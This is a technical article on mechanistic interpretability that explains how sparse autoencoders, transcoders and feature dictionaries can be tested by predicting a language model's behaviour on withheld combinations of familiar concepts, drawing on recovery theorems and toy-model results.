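# Predicting model behaviour on new input combinations as a test of interpretability explanations

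## What is being tested, and how the test is scored

Testing on withheld combinations checks an explanation of how a neural network works. An experimenter takes concepts that the explanation covers, pairs them in a way that was not used to build it, and uses the explanation to predict how the network will respond. The experimenter then runs the network and compares its response with the prediction. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks, particularly language models, by the computations inside them.

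Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide such work into three steps: researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then validate the proposals by checking whether they predict the network's behaviour well. Sharkey and colleagues regret that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers usually test an explanation by changing something inside the network and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that predicting outputs on new inputs is much rarer, and proposes it as a further measure of progress. New combinations of familiar concepts are convenient new inputs because the explanation already covers each concept, so a wrong prediction cannot be attributed to a concept it leaves out.

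### Activations, features and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. The numbers are called activations, and the list is called an activation vector. The vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

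Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions in this space. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept such as "red" as a direction. Sharkey and colleagues find two claims in the hypothesis: that the model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and that the length of a concept's vector is the concept's intensity. The activation vector for "red car" would then contain something like a red vector plus a car vector, along with whatever else the model represents at that point. A "feature" here is a concept that the model itself represents or uses. Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model. Researchers know the features for certain only in toy models, where the experimenter chooses them.

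A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions by using these nearly perpendicular directions. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the overlap between directions then causes little interference.

Superposition is the reason for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, an encoder first turns the activation vector x into the activations of a much larger number of units, the latents:

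fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The weights eᵢ measure how far x points in the direction that latent i responds to, and cᵢ sets a threshold. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding one direction dᵢ for each active latent, in proportion to its activation:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary. Training looks for the weights that make the following quantity small on average:

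‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with latent activity, which pushes the network to describe each token with few latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the explanation.

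The procedure does not guarantee that latents match features. For this reason, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use separate symbols for the two and only hope that each unknown feature of the network has a dictionary entry pointing in roughly the same direction. Latents also have no names, so Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages on which a latent was active and had it write a label, a short description of what activates the latent, such as "legal terms and court case references". Such a label is a guess, and it is commonly graded by its simulation score, the correlation between the latent's real activations and those predicted from the label alone.

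An SAE describes what an activation vector contains, but not how the model gets from one vector to the next. Transcoders address this. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes in the input of a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that transforms each token's vector separately, and learns to predict the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this latent helps to activate a later latent, but it can't show whether the later one stays off in other sentences where the surname latent is active. A transcoder's weights are the same for every input, so one can read from them how the two latents relate in general. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each and are trained while the language model stays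 frozen.

The test evaluates a whole account: the features or latents, their labels, and the rule by which they produce behaviour.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

Two accounts can agree on every observation so far and still give different predictions for a new combination of inputs. A set of codes for coloured shapes illustrates why. Thorpe devised the codes in 1989 to discuss how brains represent things, and Olah (2023) applies them to artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*. Each neuron in these codes is either on or off.

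A local code has one neuron for each pair of colour and shape, such as red circle or red square. With four colours and four shapes, it needs sixteen neurons. A semi-local code has one neuron per colour and one per shape, eight in all, and represents a red circle by turning on "red" and "circle" together. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have sixteen patterns, and it assigns a pattern to each coloured shape much as one might number them. Thorpe's semi-distributed code lies between the last two. It keeps colours and shapes apart but spreads each over several neurons, so neurons A and B together might represent green, while D and E represent square.

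Olah argues that the codes vary in two separate properties, composition and superposition, rather than along a single scale from "local" to "distributed". Composition means building a representation from independent parts. The dense code uses many neurons for each stimulus, but no part of it means "red". Like the local code, it treats every coloured shape as a separate item. There is also a trade-off between composition and superposition. If features can combine freely, m neurons can represent only about m of them, whereas the number of items that never occur together can grow exponentially with m. Composable features can be in superposition when only a few are active at a time.

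The semi-local code can already represent a new pairing, such as a red triangle, because it has a neuron for red and a neuron for triangles. The local code needs another neuron for that pairing, and the existing neurons don't determine what the new one would do. However, the local code lets a later neuron respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles and white circles, by adding up its inputs, which the semi-local code does not allow. So we have to test whether a trained network composes instead of assuming that it does.

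Olah also warns about linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations. A probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up all the neurons for red things, even though the code has no red feature. Withholding red triangles from the probe's training data would expose this, because the probe would not learn to put weight on the red-triangle neuron and would then fail to detect red in a red triangle.

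Explanations divide in the same way. A compositional account predicts behaviour from reusable parts and a rule for combining them, while a lookup dictionary has a separate entry for each observed context and no rule for any other. The sparsity penalty favours lookup dictionaries, because the sparsest possible description of an activation uses a single latent made for that activation. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) likens such extreme dictionaries to nearest-neighbour methods, which handle a new case by finding the most similar stored one. In its experiment on images of handwritten digits, the sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole memorised digits, while somewhat less sparse ones had latents for pen strokes, which many digits share. Dictionaries with composed latents, each of which stands for a frequent combination of features instead of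 a single one, fall between the compositional and lookup extremes.

Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer whichever dictionary gives the shortest adequate description. For one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they estimate that an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, describes a token's activations in about 1,405 bits. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one entry per possible context. That second figure looks like a mistake, because the formula they used for the SAE gives about 2,006 bits for this dictionary, but the SAE's description is still shorter. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because its reconstruction loses some information, unlike that of the other dictionary.

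*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines compositionality in the classical way, as the derivation of the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. If researchers divide a model into parts that do not compose, their descriptions of those parts can be locally correct and still reveal nothing about the model's overall behaviour. For example, the label "red cars" on an entry for "red car" will pass any check on red cars but does not predict how the model will handle red boats.

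### The steps of the test

1. The experimenter chooses two or more sets of concepts, such as colours and objects, and a response of the model to measure.
2. The experimenter sorts the combinations into an observed group and a withheld group, making sure that every single concept still occurs in the observed group, with other partners.
3. Using the observed group alone, the experimenter builds the account and writes down its prediction for each withheld combination.
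4. The experimenter runs the model on the withheld combinations.
5. The experimenter measures the errors and sets them beside the errors of simpler predictors.

The smallest useful split has three concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, and the pair of 1 and 3 is held out for the test. Every concept appears in training at least once. This matters because an explanation fitted without any boats has no value for them, so its failure on red boats would not show whether it can predict new combinations of familiar concepts.

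Writing the predictions down in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a label to fit the results. For example, if a latent labelled "vehicles" does not activate on "red boat", a researcher with no written prediction could easily decide that the label always meant land vehicles.

"Withheld" means withheld from the account, and the model itself may have processed the combination many times. A language model trained on much of the internet has certainly processed the words "red boat". If it has memorised something special about them, a compositional account will, and should, get that phrase wrong. Withholding combinations from the dictionary is harder, because SAEs and transcoders learn from huge amounts of text (up to billions of tokens for those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) that probably contains them. A strict test excludes the combinations from the dictionary's training data.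 A looser test withholds them only when fixing labels and combination rules, so its result applies only to those labels and rules.

### Latent, vector or output

An account can make its prediction at three places in the model, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The narrowest prediction target is the activation of a single latent. If a latent is labelled "boats", we would expect it to be active on "red boat", and about as strongly as on "blue boat". A wider target is the activation vector. The experimenter estimates a direction for each colour and each object from the observed phrases, predicts the vector for "red boat" by adding the red and boat directions to a common starting point, and measures the distance from this prediction to the real vector. The widest target is the model's output, such as how strongly it favours one answer over another.

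An explanation can predict correctly at one place and still fail at the next. A latent for boats may behave exactly as its label implies, but that leaves hundreds of other active latents unpredicted, along with the part of the vector that no latent captures. Even a good prediction of the vector may give the wrong output, because later layers can magnify a small error. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

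A correct output also doesn't show that the steps in between are correct. Gauderis and colleagues separate behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. They go further and ask for an explanation detailed enough to rebuild each component it covers to within a set tolerance. The behaviour of the whole then follows from putting the components together. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* is an example of an account that extends to the output. It replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, and the outputs of the resulting replacement model can be compared with the original's.

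### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an experimenter combines ten colours with ten objects to make 100 phrases, and asks a language model whether the object in each phrase is a vehicle. The score is how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", so a score above zero means "yes". The experimenter observes 80 phrases and withholds 20, two for each colour and two for each object, so every word still appears in eight observed phrases.

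An additive account assumes that each colour and each object shifts the score by a fixed amount. It needs 19 numbers: the score of one reference phrase, nine differences for the other colours and nine for the other objects. A lookup dictionary needs 80 entries. If the model's scores are sums of this kind, both accounts reproduce the 80 observed scores perfectly, so those scores can't be used to tell them apart. Only the additive account makes predictions for the other 20 phrases. The gap in length between the two accounts widens quickly with more sets of concepts. Adding ten sizes, for example, gives 1,000 phrases, which an additive account covers with 28 numbers.

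An explanation can also combine reusable parts with terms specific to each pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, write the response to a pair as f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, where f₁ and f₂ depend on one component each and f₁₂ depends on the particular pair. Because f₁₂ can take a different value for every pair, the formula can fit any observed data. For a pair outside the data, f₁₂ is unavailable and the prediction is f₁ + f₂. A perfect fit to the observed pairs therefore doesn't by itself show how much the reusable parts contribute to the response.

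An additive form can help a good deal but does not guarantee success. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) compares additive and non-additive networks that draw images from a few underlying factors. The non-additive network drew unseen combinations of factors poorly even in its best run. The additive network drew them well in its best and median runs but failed in its worst, where the range of factor values it had learned from had ended up in disconnected pieces.

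Now take one withheld phrase, "red boat". Suppose the model scores 2.0 on "red car", 1.2 on "blue car" and 0.4 on "blue boat". Going from blue to red adds 0.8 for cars. If it adds the same for boats, the prediction is

2.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.2

The experimenter runs the model and gets −0.5. The additive prediction was 1.2, so the interaction is −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7. The interaction is the part of the response to the combination that the separate effects of its parts don't account for. An interaction of zero would have meant that red makes the same difference to boats as to cars. Here it is large enough that the model gives the opposite answer from the one additivity predicts.

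The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. If three observed scores were 8, 4 and 2 in the same order, addition would predict 8 − 4 + 2 = 6 for the fourth phrase. If the effects actually multiply, the fourth score is 8 × 2 ÷ 4 = 4, which is an interaction of −2 on the additive scale. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction disappears. Probabilities and the raw scores from which a model computes them can differ in the same way, so the experimenter has to choose the scale before looking at the withheld results.

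### What the account has to beat

An error of 1.7 means little until one knows how well a cruder method would have done. The crudest is the average of the observed scores. In the example the average of the three is also 1.2, exactly the additive prediction, so this phrase could not have separated the two even if the model had cooperated. That is an accident of the numbers, but it shows why the test needs many withheld phrases. A convenient summary over all of them is

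1 − (sum of the account's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the observed average)

The score is 1 when an explanation predicts the model's behaviour perfectly, 0 when it does no better than always predicting the average, and negative when it does worse.

Copying the score of the nearest observed phrase, as a lookup dictionary does when it has no entry, is a stronger baseline. Both "red car" and "blue boat" share a word with "red boat". Copying from "red car" gives 2.0, an error of 2.5, while copying from "blue boat" gives 0.4, an error of 0.9, which beats the additive account. If objects affect the score far more than colours do, as they should for a question about vehicles, copying from another phrase with the same object will often do well. A small margin over this baseline is then little evidence that the colour part of an account is useful.

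The most important baseline for an interpretability explanation is a predictor fitted only to the model's outputs. Anyone can estimate 19 numbers from 80 scores without examining the model's internals. If an explanation with thousands of latents and labels predicts no better than that, its description of the internals has not improved the prediction. Sharkey and colleagues similarly call for interpretability methods in general to be compared fairly with relevant baselines on real tasks, and they note that such comparisons are uncommon.

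Knowing a model's internals can add information that its observed outputs lack. Suppose the model in the invented example contains a unit that receives 1 from "red", 1 from "boat" and nothing from "blue" or "car", and that passes on only the excess over 1.5. On the three observed phrases, the unit outputs 0. On "red boat" it receives 2, passes on 0.5, and through a weight of −3.4 lowers the score by 1.7. Because the unit does not affect the three observed outputs, no predictor fitted to them could detect it. An account that includes the unit's weights would predict −0.5 without running the model on the phrase. Such an account is compositional, although its predictions are not sums, because it consists of reusable parts and a definite rule for combining them.

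### Predicting the mistakes too

The test scores an explanation only on whether it predicts the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In the example, the model's score of −0.5 wrongly classifies a boat as not a vehicle. The additive prediction of 1.2 would classify the boat correctly, but it fails the test because it doesn't match the model's output. The explanation that includes the hidden unit passes because it predicts that output correctly. How well a model composes is therefore a separate question from how well someone can explain it.

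Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory provides a less artificial case. They study kernel models, a simplified and mathematically tractable stand-in for neural networks, on inputs whose similarity depends only on how many components they share. After training on some pairs, these models respond to every new pair with the sum f₁ + f₂, one value for each component, whatever the task. Some tasks can't be solved by any such sum. In one, six items are divided into two classes, and the model must judge whether two given items belong to the same class. A model that has learned that A goes with B and B with C should conclude that A goes with C, but these models can't. Even on tasks that a sum could solve, the models may store part of what they learn in terms specific to the training pairs, and that part is missing from their responses to new pairs. Yet someone who knew f₁ and f₂ could predict each wrong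 answer exactly.

If a more capable model is nearly always right, a person can predict most of its answers by answering the questions themselves, without any explanation of the model. Testers then need phrases the model gets wrong to distinguish a real explanation from ordinary knowledge of cars and boats, so a set of withheld combinations without any such phrases is an easy test.

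## When features can be recovered from only some of their combinations

A compositional account predicts a model's response to "red boat" by combining a part for red with a part for boats, both of which the experimenter has to work out from other phrases. Those phrases sometimes determine the parts, but they can also leave several candidates that fit every observation and give different predictions for "red boat". If activations are sums of feature directions, existing mathematics can distinguish these two cases.

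### Reading a code with a known dictionary

Write the sum as

y = Wz

where y is an activation vector of d numbers, z is a list of m feature strengths, and column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The list z is the code for y. When there are more features than dimensions, some nonzero lists v give Wv = 0, and adding any multiple of such a v to a code leaves y unchanged. Every activation vector that has a code therefore has infinitely many. Take two dimensions and three features, with red at (1, 0), boat at (0, 1) and ferry at (1, 1). The vector (1, 1) could mean red and boat together, ferry alone, or half of each of the three.

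Sparsity narrows the choice of possible codes. If at most k features are active at once, two codes for the same y differ in at most 2k entries, so the code is unique as long as W maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. This is the spark condition. In the example, any two of the three directions are independent, so the code is unique if only one feature is active at a time, but not if two can be active at once.

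The restricted isometry property is a stronger requirement that adds a safety margin. For some δ below 1, it demands

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. W then roughly preserves the distance between any two sparse codes, so it cannot squeeze different codes into the same vector. The property comes from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, random directions have it with high probability once d reaches some constant times k log(m/k). A nonlinear procedure can then find the code. Basis pursuit, for example, takes all the codes that satisfy Wz = y and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size.

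These conditions cover every set of k features, whether or not the set appears in the data, so anyone who had the right W could recover the features from a withheld combination as easily as from a familiar one.

### Recovering the dictionary as well

Interpretability researchers must infer both the directions in W and the codes from activation vectors alone. For any invertible m-by-m matrix M, the dictionary WM with the codes M⁻¹z gives exactly the same activations as W with z. Sparsity again helps, because most choices of M turn sparse codes into dense ones. One can always reorder the features, or double a direction and halve its strengths, but neither change affects prediction.

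In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that, under the spark condition, k + 1 randomly drawn examples of every possible set of k features determine both the dictionary and the codes with probability one, up to the order and scale of the features. But a million features with 100 active at a time form about 10⁴⁴² sets, and because the guarantee requires examples of all of them, it leaves no new combinations on which to test predictions.

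Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) later removed that requirement in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. They showed that a small collection of sets can be enough if it has the singleton intersection property, which means that for each feature, the observed sets containing it have only that feature in common. For example, if six features are arranged in a circle and only neighbouring pairs are observed, feature 2 occurs in {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which share only feature 2. The same is true of every other feature, so six of the fifteen pairs are enough to recover all six directions, and the other nine can be held back. The theorem requires 16 sufficiently varied examples of each observed pair. Recovery also works with noisy data, though the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise.

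The three-concept split mentioned earlier, in which concept 1 occurs with 2 and 2 with 3, lacks this property if those pairs are all the data. Concept 1 never appears without concept 2. Suppose that a dictionary contains w₁ − w₂ in place of w₁. It reproduces every observed pair of 1 and 2, because

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = z₁(w₁ − w₂) + (z₁ + z₂)w₂

and the right-hand side still uses only two entries, neither of them negative. For the withheld pair of 1 and 3, however, adding this dictionary's directions gives w₁ − w₂ + w₃, which is wrong by the whole of w₂. Examples of concept 1 with a fourth concept would have exposed the mistake. So it is not enough that each concept appears somewhere in the observed data. It has to appear with different partners.

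Two features that always occur together are the extreme case. If red and boat are always active at equal strength t, their contribution is t(w_red + w_boat), and a single latent pointing along w_red + w_boat reproduces it with one entry instead of two. If their strengths vary independently, the data determine the plane that the two directions span, but many pairs of directions in that plane fit equally well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, concludes more generally that no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Separating red from boat requires an example of a red thing that is not a boat, or a boat that is not red.

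Even the right dictionary may not be enough to identify which features are active in a withheld combination. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six directions in five dimensions, where the first five are perpendicular and the sixth is w₁ + w₃ + w₅. The six neighbouring pairs determine this dictionary. But w₁ + w₃ equals w₆ − w₅, so the withheld pair of 1 and 3 produces the same activation vector as the observed pair of 5 and 6 with feature 5 at negative strength. An ordinary SAE would avoid this ambiguity because its latents cannot go below zero. The example still shows two separate requirements. The observed combinations must be varied enough to determine the directions, and the directions must be spread out enough to keep the withheld combinations distinct.

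### Represented linearly, read nonlinearly

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. Linear probes are much simpler, and it is tempting to assume that they will do whenever features have directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two ideas. Linear representation means y = Wz. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed probe vector bᵢ whose product with y comes within some tolerance ε of the feature's strength. Since

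bᵢ·y = zᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ)

the probe for one feature also picks up every other active feature whose direction it overlaps with. The second term is interference. The feature directions themselves need not be perpendicular for it to vanish. With "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both features perfectly, since each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. But once features outnumber dimensions, some overlaps have to remain, and with k features active they can add up.

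The total stays below ε even in the worst case if every overlap is below ε/k. Random directions achieve this when d is of order k² log m. Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement does much better, because reading all k-sparse codes linearly takes at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Nonlinear recovery needs only the order of k log(m/k), but giving the linear probe a threshold and a cut-off at zero, as in an SAE's encoder units, barely changes the number of dimensions it needs.

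Barin-Pacela and colleagues work through an example with these formulas, setting the unknown constants to 1. For a million features with 100 active at once, about 920 dimensions suffice for nonlinear recovery, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. A language model with 4,096 dimensions per activation vector would fall between these figures. Because the true constants are unknown, the figures illustrate the gap between k and k² but are not thresholds for any actual model.

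The quadratic cost also comes from insisting that no combination whatever should fail. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less: the active set is chosen without regard to the directions, the directions are random, and the reading has to succeed with high probability. Without noise, the sufficient dimension is then

d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p)

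where p is the accepted chance of failure. For the same million features with 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,000 dimensions, whereas the worst-case construction of Garg and colleagues, constants included, needs over 2 million. Both numbers are sufficient and not necessary, but they suggest that the gap between typical and worst combinations is far larger than the one between 920 and 20,000.

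A withheld combination chosen for its meaning may not be typical, because trained models do not place their features at random. Vompa points out that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so each helps a probe detect the other when they occur together, as they usually do. A probe for "Christmas" lacks that help in "Christmas in July". A test on withheld combinations uses these less usual pairings, and the guarantee for random directions gives little assurance about them.

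### A theory of atomic features

These results assume that the number of features is known, but nobody knows it for a real language model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask what follows if it is unknown. They postulate that a fixed dictionary of M directions reproduces every activation exactly, that at most K features are active per input, that no feature has negative strength, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They call these features atomic.

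Their uniqueness theorem requires that, for every set of K features, the possible inputs include cases where exactly those features are active, at strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. Under that condition, no dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than K entries per input. Any other dictionary that reproduces them with M directions and K entries per input is the original in a different order. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K entries on some input.

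An everyday example shows why merging features has no overall benefit. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree" to save a word. But they would then need both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" to describe a tree in a field, so their vocabulary would be as large as before and the description would be longer. The argument depends on trees sometimes appearing without sidewalks. Richness is also a very strong assumption when stated for all possible inputs, since it includes every combination of K concepts, however absurd.

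The second main result, the recovery principle, applies to the dictionaries that people can actually train, which are too small and see only some of the possible inputs. Let pᵢ be the share of training inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features beyond the m most common. A dictionary of size m, trained with the right K to within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, approximately recovers every feature for which

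pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

with C a constant that does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries thus recover a growing list of features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak in size: if the share of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², it covers only on the order of √m features, though simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered far more.

Here the training inputs need not contain every combination of features. The main condition is that when one feature is active, each other feature has at least some minimum probability of being inactive. This adds a minimum frequency to the singleton intersection property. The training inputs could therefore meet the condition without including any red boats, as long as they included red things that weren't boats and boats that weren't red.

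Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

1. Many features in a small SAE reappear in all larger SAEs trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough SAEs recover both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them, such as "music" and "jazz".

The third prediction required a separate theorem, because jazz never occurs without music and so breaks the condition on co-occurrence. The directions are then no longer unique, because one can subtract some of the music direction from the jazz direction and raise the strength of music to compensate. This does not change which inputs each feature is active on, and the theorem guarantees only that those sets of inputs can be recovered. The prediction also goes against the common observation of feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several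 narrow ones in a larger SAE. According to the theory, the narrow ones are composed latents. An SAE with room for only two latents does best to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", but one with room for three can separate pet, dog and cat, so the broad latent returns.

They tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 latents. Two latents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the NVIDIA model had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different selections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched. Some of these selections overlapped, which by itself could produce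 matches. But when principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, was applied to the same selections, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually about 1%.

The third prediction was tested by looking for latents that detect words' first letters, places and biological species, at several levels of detail. At every level, detection was on average best at the two largest SAE sizes. The latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew and then recovered, as the theory predicts. That dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so the number of active latents may explain splitting better than dictionary size does.

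These tests of stability show that much of what an SAE finds does not depend on its size or on the particular text. A dictionary of memorised contexts would be unlikely to be this stable. But latents can also persist because all the SAEs share a training method and its biases, and about 30% of the directions did not persist. None of the tests involved predicting a model's behaviour, on withheld combinations or otherwise, and embedding models do not generate text. Peng and colleagues suggest trying the internal activations of language models next.

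### What a model can do with a new combination

Recovering features does not show how the model uses them. Lippl and Stachenfeld work this out for their kernel models, the simplified stand-ins for neural networks whose responses to new pairs are always sums f₁ + f₂. Their general theorem is that the response to an input with any number of components is a sum of terms, one for each component and one for each group of components that also occurred together in some training example. They call such a group a conjunction and the property conjunction-wise additivity. The terms can have any value, but a conjunction absent from training contributes nothing.

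Under this rule, a model can still answer correctly on some combinations that were missing from training. Suppose a model receives a question, a colour and an object, and is trained on everything except red boats. On a red boat, it can still use the terms for the pairs it has seen, such as "Is it red?" with red and "Is it a boat?" with boat. For the question "Is it red?", the model answers correctly if the colour term is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the object terms are zero. For "Is it a boat?", the roles of colour and object are swapped. This solution would be unavailable if training had never paired "Is it a boat?" with boats.

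With only two components, no such pair terms are left for a new input, which is why these models fail the same-class task mentioned earlier. Let A, B and C form one class and D, E and F the other. Training shows that A goes with B, B with C, D with E and E with F, and that B does not go with E. This is enough for a person to work out every other pair. Now withhold (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C). The model's responses to them are sums, so

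f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

If a positive response means "same class", the left side has to be positive and the right side negative. No values of f₁ and f₂ satisfy both conditions. A model can still put items in order, because it can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

Even on a task that the rule permits, the model makes errors on new pairs because they lack the terms it stored for particular training pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a formula for this error. In one example, the model must add two numbers between −4 and 4 but trains only on pairs that include a zero. If its representation encodes pairs moderately strongly, its answers on new pairs are two-thirds of the correct sum, so it answers 2 when asked for 2 + 1.

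Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar behaviour in image networks with standard training. Sums over familiar conjunctions predicted the networks' responses well, and the networks' answers to new additions were too small, as the theory predicts. Lippl and Stachenfeld also used a task where a context decides which of two features matters. They withheld so many combinations that the context alone gave the right answer on two-thirds of the training examples. The networks relied on that shortcut and did worse than chance on the withheld combinations, although the rule permits a correct solution.

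They did not test language models. The theorem assumes a fixed representation in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. It also concerns combinations absent from the model's training data, whereas a language model may well have a term specific to "red boat".

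## Toy models in which the explanation becomes a lookup table

The recovery theorems describe what the activations determine in principle. In practice, an SAE or a transcoder learns whatever makes its training loss small, and if that loss penalises active latents, memorising combinations can give a lower loss than learning reusable parts. Toy models show this most clearly, because the experimenter knows the true features.

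### The price of two latents

The SAE loss given earlier includes an L1 penalty, λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1, and both are active at strength 1, so that x = w₁ + w₂. Two separate latents reconstruct x with an activation of 1 each, and the penalty (leaving out λ) is 1 + 1 = 2. A single composed latent along w₁ + w₂ reconstructs x just as well, and its penalty is the length of w₁ + w₂, which is √2, or about 1.41. For k such features, the penalty is k with separate latents and √k with a composed one. The gap is larger if the penalty counts active latents instead, because it is then k with separate latents and 1 with a composed one.

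The composed latent need not cause errors when a feature occurs alone. If the strengths z₁ and z₂ are always 0 or 1, three latents can compute

max(0, z₁ − z₂), max(0, z₂ − z₁) and max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1)

The first latent is active for feature 1 alone, the second for feature 2 alone, and the third for both together. This is a lookup table with three entries. It reconstructs every input perfectly and its loss is never higher than that of the two reusable latents, so training favours it whenever there is room for the extra latent. An accurate label for its first entry would be "red, but not a boat".

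Dictionary size limits the incentive to learn composed latents, which each represent a combination of features. Ten colours and ten objects need 20 latents if each feature has its own, but 100 if each colour-object pair does. Composed latents can also be less sparse. If three features from each of two sets are active at once, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active latents, while a dictionary of single features needs six.

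Allowing too few latents to be active at once has a similar effect, even without an L1 penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. The SAE with the smallest average error mixes the features, because tilting a latent slightly towards the other feature adds little error when its own feature occurs alone and reduces the error a lot when both occur. With both features at strength 1, a tilt of 10 degrees raises the squared error on a lone feature from 0 to 0.03 but lowers the error on the pair from 1 to 0.66.

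### Composed latents in a four-feature model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for the effect in about the smallest setting possible. Their data had two "colours", x₁ and x₂, and two "shapes", y₁ and y₂, and every input contained one colour and one shape. A toy network compressed the four features into two numbers, storing x₁ and x₂ as opposite directions on one axis and y₁ and y₂ as opposite directions on the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on those two numbers.

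In the first dataset, the colour and shape in an input always had the same strength. The SAEs tended to learn the diagonals, which stand for pairs such as x₂ with y₁, and only one of five training runs found any true features. Changing the learning rate and the penalty over two orders of magnitude barely helped. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. An extra penalty on similar latent directions didn't help either, since the four diagonals are as far apart as the four true directions.

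A commenter objected that the first dataset did not contain the features Anders and colleagues had intended. Colour and shape always had equal strength, so every data point lay on one of the two diagonals, and nothing in the data singled out the original axes. An SAE that found the diagonals had therefore described the data correctly. Anders agreed that the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'" in that case.

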